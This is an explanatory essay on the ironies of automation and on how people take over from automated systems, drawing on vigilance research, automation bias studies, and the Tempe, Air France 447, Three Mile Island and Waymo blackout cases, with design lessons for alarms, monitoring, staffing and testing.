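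A human backup may become weaker as the automation becomes more reliable. If a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year for 30 years has about a one in five chance of ever experiencing such a failure. Making the system ten times more reliable would only halve the number of accidents if operators went from missing one failure in ten to missing one in two. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

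In a 2017 tribute that borrows the title of Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing the original. Strauch, who had worked for the NTSB, thought the problems Bainbridge described were still unresolved. But her argument depends on several claims about how people behave, and the experiments support some of them better than others.

### How attention declines

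During the Second World War, British airmen used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and highly motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they flew. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book about the workload of tank crews and similar teams, describes how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one small step each second. Occasionally it jumped twice as far, and they had to report each double step. Their detection accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

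Bainbridge's half-hour limit is too strict if it means people stop noticing things, because Mackworth's volunteers still caught most of the double jumps. But the jumps came every two or three minutes on average. A reactor operator may wait years for a dangerous failure, and people detect rare signals less well than frequent ones.

In many experiments, people became more cautious about reporting a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. They did not necessarily become less able to see one. This caution is sensible if most apparent signals are false alarms, but it is dangerous in someone whose job is to catch the rare real one.

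Complacency is when people check automation less after it has worked well, and it involves choosing where to look. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The share it caught stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

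After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated system had constant reliability detected roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths among those whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

The result fits only part of Bainbridge's argument. The volunteers tended to become complacent when the system's reliability was constant, even if it was fairly low, so predictability seems to matter as well as a good record. They also monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Operators are often busy, and a busy person has good reason to spend less time on equipment that seems to need little attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple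 practice does not overcome it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to monitor the system and intervene if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash describes failures of both the software and the operator.

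The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before any emergency response, so that the car would not react to false alarms. The car therefore sounded an alert and began to slow down only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving.

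The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the journey. She looked up about a second before impact, too late to steer or brake effectively. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, but it also blamed Uber for inadequate safety procedures, poor supervision and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. Cameras recorded the operators at work, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

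Watching television is different from the gradual decline in Mackworth's experiment, and an operator could have paid attention, since the software had been driving for only 19 minutes. But Uber relied on its operators to obey a rule for hours while the car gave them little to do, and it rarely checked whether they obeyed it. Over hundreds of such drives, some lapses were predictable.

### Losing track of the situation

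Even an operator who is looking at the road or the instruments may not understand what is happening. Endsley and Kiris studied this in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice or make decisions. They varied how much of the task the system handled and then made the system fail.

People with a poorer understanding of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less of their understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people given a ready-made answer processed information passively, while those who had to choose a route worked out for themselves how its parts fitted together. Strauch cites a similar finding by Wickens and Kessel, whose participants detected failures better when controlling a system than when monitoring its automation.

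These experiments support Bainbridge's claim that people who only monitor a process lack a current picture of its state, but they were too short to show whether skills fade over years of disuse. To test that, researchers need to study people who have spent their careers working with automation.

### Which flying skills fade?

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Only two said that they at least sometimes practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, turned off.

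The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. On the arrival, pilots without either aid left their assigned course in only one of 48 cases, although they missed 15% of their speed targets, compared with 8% on autopilot. Their navigation was much worse. A computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and changes course at each point on the route. Pilots who had to do this themselves, using older radio beacons, could still operate the equipment but often lost track of where they were and what came next. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Only one pilot completed the task without an error.

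Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify them:

| Fault | Pilots who checked other instruments | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind the true altitude | 69% | 75% strayed from their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator gave a wrong direction | 63% | 38% strayed from their assigned heading |
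| All airspeed readings were wrong | 94% | 94% slowed until the stall warning sounded |

With one exception, every pilot noticed each time that something was wrong, but they had trouble responding. In the airspeed test, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in training did no better, possibly because they had practised only a few familiar faults.

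The experimenters asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors and had more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that such pilots may lose their skills because they stop following what the automation does. That is plausible, but easily distracted people might also perform worse for other reasons, and 16 pilots is a small sample. The study also had not tested these pilots earlier, so it shows what they found difficult but not how much they had forgotten.

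The encouraging findings on hand-flying call for some caution. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, tested 57 Airbus pilots on an approach and landing without automatic guidance and found that practice and training had a significant effect. Casner and colleagues also saw some rustiness, and they warn that their result applies only to pilots who had originally learned to fly by hand very well.

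### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident bureau, describes how the pilots had to take over from the automation after a temporary and survivable failure.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Because the readings no longer agreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. The speed shown on the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds. If the pilots had kept the nose and engine power close to their cruise settings, the aircraft would have continued safely.

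Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. None of the three identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

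The stall warning was confusing because it could stop as the situation got worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped. If the pilot then lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings could become valid again and the warning would return, even though the situation was improving.

The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. The BEA also described their surprise when the autopilot disconnected, their poor coordination and the lack of a clear display of the inconsistent speeds. This closely fits Bainbridge's account, because two people with little practice at the task had to diagnose a fault immediately, without a good picture of what the aircraft was doing.

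The pilots of flight 447 noticed the disconnection at once and took control within seconds, so boredom or inattention does not explain the accident. They failed to diagnose the problem, much as pilots in a later study by Casner and colleagues did under easier conditions. But the outcome was not inevitable, because other crews had kept control after similar losses of airspeed readings on A330s and A340s. The Qantas captain in 2008 still had reliable speeds on another display, which the crew of flight 447 at first lacked.

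### Doctors after the arrival of AI

Skill loss may also occur in medicine, although the best-known study does not establish its cause. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations that the centres still carried out without AI with those from the three months before it was introduced.

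Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

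The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres also performed 734 examinations with AI in the second period, bringing the total to 1,382, over 70% more than before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients examined without AI may also have differed in unrecorded ways. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. It is at least as plausible that the doctors kept their skill but searched less carefully after getting used to a machine that drew their attention to growths.

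### Following wrong advice

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. People may fail to act because the automation gives no warning, or act wrongly because they follow its advice. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, the instruments always showed the correct information, but students with a mostly reliable automated aid responded to 59% of the events that the aid missed, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

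Doctors are also susceptible. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had received at least 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from a version of ChatGPT. One group received advice with no deliberate errors, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group without deliberate errors averaged 84.9% and the other group 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

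The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than none, because it had no group working without AI. In an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), American clinicians diagnosing acute breathing problems were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model, and pictures explaining the predictions did not significantly help. Both studies used written cases, so the doctors could not examine a patient or ask a colleague.

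Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combinations tended to lose performance when the AI was better than the person and gain when the person was better. We would expect this from Bainbridge's "impossible task", since a weaker judge will sometimes reject good advice and accept bad advice.

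These experiments used much weaker AI systems than today's, and later trials have had mixed results. Everett and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 clinicians to diagnose cases with conventional resources or with a chatbot that compared its own assessment with theirs. Accuracy was 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with the chatbot. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference from the combined scores was not statistically significant.

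In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or AI-supported screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the scan. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed that cancers appeared between screenings at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not worse, so any automation bias among the radiologists was not strong enough to cancel the benefits. But the trial did not test the AI without radiologists, so it cannot show what their judgement added.

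### Does more automation make failures worse?

The broadest evidence for a trade-off comes from comparisons between degrees of automation. A hospital computer might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, diagnose the patient, recommend a treatment or administer it, and each step leaves less for the doctor to do. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that a higher degree of automation improves performance in normal conditions but makes failures harder to handle. They call this the lumberjack effect because a taller tree has further to fall.

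A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation tended to go with better routine performance but worse performance after people had to resume the task manually. The rank correlations were 0.51 and −0.34, on a scale where 1 means that more automation always went with better performance and −1 means that it always went with worse. A value of −0.34 means that the more automated of two conditions gave the worse manual performance in roughly two cases out of three. Manual performance was most likely to suffer when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

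Results varied considerably around the average, and some experiments found no loss at all. In most of the experiments, the participants were not professional operators. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) therefore tested the prediction with expert operators performing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, and did not find the expected trade-off.

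This was the latest in a long series of simulator studies. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, lists earlier ones going back to 1997. In a response to another researcher, they welcomed the idea that a theory of operators' behaviour should include teamwork and trust as well as how individuals process information. Members of a control-room crew can share tasks and question each other's conclusions, while a volunteer in a laboratory usually works alone.

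Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study was not a proper test of the effect. Expert crews are hard to recruit and a small study can easily miss a moderate effect, so some caution is reasonable. However, if students who have just learned a task show the effect and experts do not, the size of the effect among students is a poor guide to what will happen in a power plant.

Hollnagel and Dekker call human variability "an indispensable asset" and object to treating it as a defect. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams received a new system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The standard display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation they rearranged it through a long series of steps. They came to call the result the "normal" screen. An observer who only compared their actions with the manual might have recorded a series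 of deviations.

Bainbridge could accept this example, since she also believed operators become more important as systems become more advanced. The anaesthetic teams worked with the display every day, knew what they needed from it and could see at once whether their changes had helped. The co-pilots of flight 447 had none of these advantages when they took over. Variability helps when people have the skill and information to adapt well, but they can lose both while the automation does the work.

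The same point may explain much of the disagreement about the lumberjack effect. The harm may depend on how much of the task people still perform and how recently they have practised the rest, which the degree of automation measures only roughly. A nuclear crew following an automated procedure can discuss it and keep operating other parts of the plant, so they may stay more involved than a student watching a fully automatic navigation task. This would also fit the finding that the harm tends to begin when the automation chooses the action, because people then no longer have to decide what the information means for them.

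Simulators also leave out the long quiet periods that concerned Bainbridge. Crews enter a simulator expecting something to go wrong within hours, which they have little reason to expect on an ordinary night shift. Jamieson and Skraaning could be right about alert professionals, and Bainbridge could be right about the same people after six uneventful months.

A decisive experiment would compare many experienced crews who had used different degrees of automation for months and then faced a failure without warning. Nobody could safely run it in a working reactor. Airlines could get closer by using flight recordings of every unexpected autopilot disconnection, including those that crews handled without difficulty, to check whether pilots who had recently flown by hand responded better.

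## How should a system be designed so that a person can take over?

Designers cannot stop attention from lapsing, but they decide what operators see, which alarms sound, how much warning operators get and how many are on duty. The accident at Three Mile Island shows how much these decisions matter. Several people were awake and busy in the control room, but for more than two hours they did not discover that a valve was open.

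### Showing the valve, not the command

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, and a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received a signal to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators took this to mean the valve had closed and disregarded other signs that it had not.

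Emergency pumps started automatically and would have prevented the damage to the core if the operators had let them run. But the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, seemed too high, and the operators had learned not to let the tank fill up. They cut the flow from the pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was out of the water for long periods and suffered severe damage.

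The President's Commission also reported that the plant's owner had installed the light after the same kind of failure a year earlier. The owner had therefore recognised the problem but chosen the wrong instrument. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counted three such valves stuck open in about 150 openings at plants from the same manufacturer, or one in 50. A light that shows the command misleads operators when the valve sticks, which is when they need the light.

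A display should therefore show the measured state of the equipment, using a sensor that does not depend on the command. US regulations (eCFR) now require reactor designers to provide "direct indication of relief and safety valve position" in the control room. One method is to listen to the valve with acoustic sensors. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests on six types of valve, in which the sound level was 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it shut.

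The same rule applies to automation modes, such as "climb" or "hold altitude" on an autopilot. After a pilot turns a switch to "approach", the switch points to that mode even if the computer has not picked up the runway's radio beam and is still in its previous mode. The American rule for airliners, eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, requires the cockpit to show the current mode, any mode waiting to start and any change the system makes by itself. It does not accept the position of the selector switch as an indication.

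The airliner rule also requires that both pilots have a control on their control wheels for quickly disconnecting the autopilot. Disconnecting it must set off a warning that they can see, hear and distinguish from every other warning. In normal conditions, it must also cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. The limit matters because an autopilot may be holding the controls against an imbalance, and if it disconnects suddenly, the pilot has to steady the aircraft before doing anything else.

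Operators also benefit from seeing how much correction the automation is applying. In Bainbridge's example of the leaking tank, a display of the inlet valve's position over the last few hours would reveal the leak long before the level dropped.

More instruments do not necessarily help a person take over. For *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980), Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues built a full-size photographic model of the Three Mile Island control room and had the crew walk through the first 150 minutes of the accident. The room's vertical panels held 1,900 displays, and a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of them. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels to make them usable.

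Malone and colleagues blamed the errors on the equipment, procedures and training rather than on the operators. That may be too generous, since the operators had other evidence that the valve was open. The President's Commission accepted that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps on, but thought that "operator error" did not explain why they turned them down. Looking beyond operator error is more useful to designers, because they can change an indicator light much more easily than people's habit of trusting it.

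### How many alarms are real?

More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The firm that designed the plant had recognised this danger but never resolved it. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a pump has a fault in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks on a healthy pump. In 100,000 checks, it will catch 99 of the 100 faults and give 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 checks. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

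Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, leads to the same answer:

P(fault | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

Most alarms are false even with a 99% detection rate. Healthy pumps are so much more common than faulty ones that the 1% of them that set off an alarm outnumber all the faulty pumps.

People learn from experience how often an alarm is right. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. An operator who did this with the pump would respond to 9% of alarms and, if unable to tell true alarms from false ones, would deal with only about 9 of the 99 faults the detector had caught. The operator has a reason to ignore some alarms, because each response takes time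 away from other work. Uber's engineers had a similar reason for delaying emergency braking by one second in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

Designers can raise the detector's threshold, which reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more faults. They can also require two detectors to agree. The table shows invented but realistic results for 100,000 checks.

| Design | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
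|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| One detector with a higher threshold (catches 90%, 0.1% false alarms) | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two independent detectors that must agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two detectors that must agree, but share the cause of a tenth of their false alarms | 98 | 108 | 48% |

Requiring two detectors to agree is a very good way to reduce false alarms if the detectors are independent. If a shared component such as wiring causes one false alarm in ten, half the benefit is lost. A person can act as the second detector by checking a separate instrument, as long as it doesn't use the same sensor as the first detector.

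Too many alarms can make a fault hard to find, even when every alarm is correct. When a cooling pump stops, for example, alarms for low flow, low pressure and high temperature soon follow. Malone and colleagues found that the alarms at Three Mile Island had no order of priority. A better system shows the stopped pump first and groups the other alarms beneath it. But the grouping program, which hides expected alarms, could also hide a second, unrelated fault, so engineers have to test it as carefully as the alarms themselves.

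### How long does a takeover take?

Researchers have studied takeovers most closely in cars. With conditional automation, the car drives itself on some roads, and the driver may do something else but must take over when the car requests it. Takeover time normally means the time from the request until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Across the conditions they collected, the average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest was an outlier, since *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which used the same data, found no other average above 8.7 seconds.

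A manufacturer might conclude that ten seconds' warning is plenty. But each figure is the average for a group of drivers, and Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer. It is these drivers who crash. Suppose half of all drivers take over within 2.5 seconds and the times have a long tail, as reaction times usually do:

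T = 2.5 × e^(0.5z) seconds

Here z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The average takeover time is 2.8 seconds, close to the average in the studies, but one driver in 20 needs more than 5.7 seconds and one in 100 needs more than 8. At 70 mph, a car covers 250 metres in 8 seconds. If 100,000 cars each request one takeover a month, about 1,000 drivers a month will need more than 8 seconds.

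Zhang and colleagues also found that the average and the spread of takeover times rise together, so whatever slows the typical driver slows the slowest drivers even more. A designer who looks only at averages will therefore underestimate the danger of letting drivers hold a phone, for example.

A takeover continues after the driver first touches the wheel. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024) cites evidence that drivers can need up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car. Some drivers in that research looked at the road after the request, went back to their phones, and only then took over. A driver may also brake within a second without understanding why a takeover was needed, much as the Lion Air captains pulled back on the column minutes before anyone diagnosed the fault.

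Drivers took over faster when they had nothing in their hands and no visual task, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a review of 51 studies, found that takeover times were about 65% shorter with takeover alerts and about 15% shorter with head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road.

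Drivers also took over faster in urgent situations because they had to, but a hurried takeover can be a bad one. A sensible system therefore requests a takeover early, with a signal people can hear or feel. It allows enough time for the slowest driver the manufacturer expects and has a plan for when that driver does not respond.

These findings come mostly from simulators, where people know they are in an experiment, and takeover times in real cars can differ substantially. Many real takeovers also begin without a request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) studied partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to watch the road throughout. Drivers often took over on their own initiative, so the researchers had to time their actions from when the automation disengaged. If the car misses a hazard, it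 will not issue a request, and the driver can respond only if they are watching the road.

### What driver monitoring misses

Manufacturers of partly automated cars use cameras to check where drivers are looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes that this monitoring did not prevent. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

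In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, the driver was looking back and forth between the road and the car's central screen. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The driver ahead of him had seen the stopped car and swerved around it. The system alerted drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and each glance at the road restarted the count.

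In Philadelphia, eight days later, the camera recorded the driver looking forwards for the last five seconds before the crash, but she was probably looking at a phone on top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same model of car, matched her seat setting, body position and arm position, and had him hold a phone in the same place. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system classified him as watching the road. The driver was also impaired and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, so better monitoring alone might not have prevented the crash.

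The NTSB compared Ford's system with the criteria that Euro NCAP, a European car safety organisation, sets for its highest ratings:

| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detects a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| What restarts the count | A brief glance at the road | 2 seconds looking at the road |
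| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must detect it |

In the San Antonio crash, the driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Under Euro NCAP's criteria, he would probably have received an extra alert, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds between glances away. But he had already received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and gone back to the screen after each. An alert can prompt drivers to look up but cannot make them keep watching the road, so a system also needs a stronger response for those who keep looking away.

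Cameras are still better than the older method, which checks whether the driver's hands are turning the wheel slightly and does not measure where the driver is looking. The NTSB recommended that US regulators require systems that add up short glances and can distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it. Cameras cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it, so good monitoring removes only the most obvious lapses.

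### How many people does a fleet need?

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, but it can send a request for help to a person in an office. One person can serve many cars, and designers need to work out how many.

Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles, and each needs 30 seconds of help every two hours, or 7,200 seconds. The average number of busy assistants is

1,000 × 30 / 7,200 ≈ 4.2

Five people could therefore do the work, but requests don't arrive at regular intervals. Under the usual queueing formulas, which assume that requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, about 62% of requests on an ordinary day would have to wait, and the average delay would be 22 seconds. With eight people, only 7% would wait, and the average delay would be less than a second.

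If something disrupts the whole city and each car needs help 20 times as often, or every six minutes, the work would keep 83 people busy. The eight on duty can answer 16 requests a minute, while the cars would at first send about 167. If each car stops until it gets an answer, about 730 of the 1,000 will be standing still after ten minutes. The number levels off at around 900 because stopped cars make no new requests, and by then each car waits nearly an hour for an answer.

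Eight people are enough for 1,000 vehicles because random requests from separate cars tend to average out. An event that affects every car at once removes that advantage, just as a second alarm detector doesn't help when the same cause makes both fail.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and had the cars pull over and park.

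The city held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The city also complained that Waymo was slow to answer, once taking almost an hour.

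Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. They relied on the assumption that a person would be free to answer quickly, which stopped being true as the fleet grew. Waymo has since given the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer requests for confirmation. It has also set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

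Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that bad queue management might have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered requests for help mattered. Answering car A first achieves nothing if it cannot move until car B does. Smith made clear that he was speculating, but Waymo's later decision to prioritise requests suggests he had identified a real weakness. He also pointed out that a power cut could have taken down the mobile network, leaving the cars without remote help.

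Two months after the blackout, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They answer questions from the cars, which can reject their advice, and do not watch the cars continuously. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialised team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, but have since relaxed the rule.

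Waymo's cars probably handle nearly everything themselves on an ordinary day, as Human Progress infers from the company's low ratio of operators to cars. But nobody outside the company can tell how much spare capacity 70 operators provide, because that depends on how often the cars need help. If all 3,000 cars are on the road and each request takes 30 seconds, every operator is busy once each car requests help every 21 minutes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo also declined to give the ratio of operators to vehicles or to say when it would increase its capacity.

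Markey's office is also concerned about transmission delays, which Waymo puts at 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those abroad. For a stopped car waiting for advice, that difference hardly matters compared with minutes in a queue. Such delays matter more at Tesla, whose remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph.

A quick answer can also be wrong. The same report cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car was able to reject bad advice but did not. More staff would not have prevented this error, and pressure to clear a queue may well lead to more wrong answers.

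Reducing the number of requests, as Waymo has done, is a good way to prepare for the next power cut, but it helps less with a flood, an earthquake or a faulty update, which could produce a surge of different requests. A company can prepare for these by training other employees to help, or by sharing staff between cities, which works as long as only one city has a problem. Keeping 20 times the normal staff on standby for a disaster would be unreasonable, so the cars also need a safe way to get out of traffic when nobody answers.

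### Testing the takeover

Engineers can verify much of a takeover without an operator. They can check that the alarm sounds within the specified time, that the disconnect button works and that the display shows a stuck valve as open. The best way is to inject faults, which means deliberately causing the failures the design is supposed to handle. The NTSB's test of the Ford camera exposed a serious gap. The test needed only a car, a phone and a volunteer, so Ford could have run it before selling the car.

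A remote-assistance service also needs a load test. Its engineers can replay a day's requests at 20 times the normal rate to see how the queue behaves, without putting a car on the road. Waymo could not tell from its success in smaller outages what would happen in a large one, because a queue can work well until demand exceeds capacity and then fail quickly.

Validation requires test participants who are like the real operators, and they should not know which failure is coming or when. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well and consistently to emergencies presented as they had been in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same kinds of emergency came unexpectedly. A company that tests its operators only with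 familiar exercises will therefore overestimate how prepared they are.

Practising with surprises seems to help people take over. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) gave ten pilots varied and unpredictable exercises in handling a damaged aircraft, while ten others practised the same skills in a predictable way. The first group did better when tested on a surprise problem that required those skills. The experiment had only 20 pilots and tested them soon after training, so it cannot show how long the benefit lasts. Drivers also take over faster after an earlier takeover, although they may simply have been expecting another.

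Operators at Three Mile Island spent only 5% of their training time on simulators, although Malone and colleagues argued that the operators' essential skill was diagnosing what was happening in the plant. The training met every government standard. After the accident, regulations called for simulators that could reproduce the kind of leak the operators had failed to recognise. Applicants for a reactor licence must also describe a programme for requalifying operators.

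Companies can also inject faults into normal work. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage, then tell the screener that the image was a test. This measures how many weapons screeners miss on an ordinary shift better than any simulator can. The tests may also keep screeners alert. In laboratory searches for rare objects, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people missed fewer objects after short bursts of practice in which the objects appeared often and people learned immediately whether they were right.

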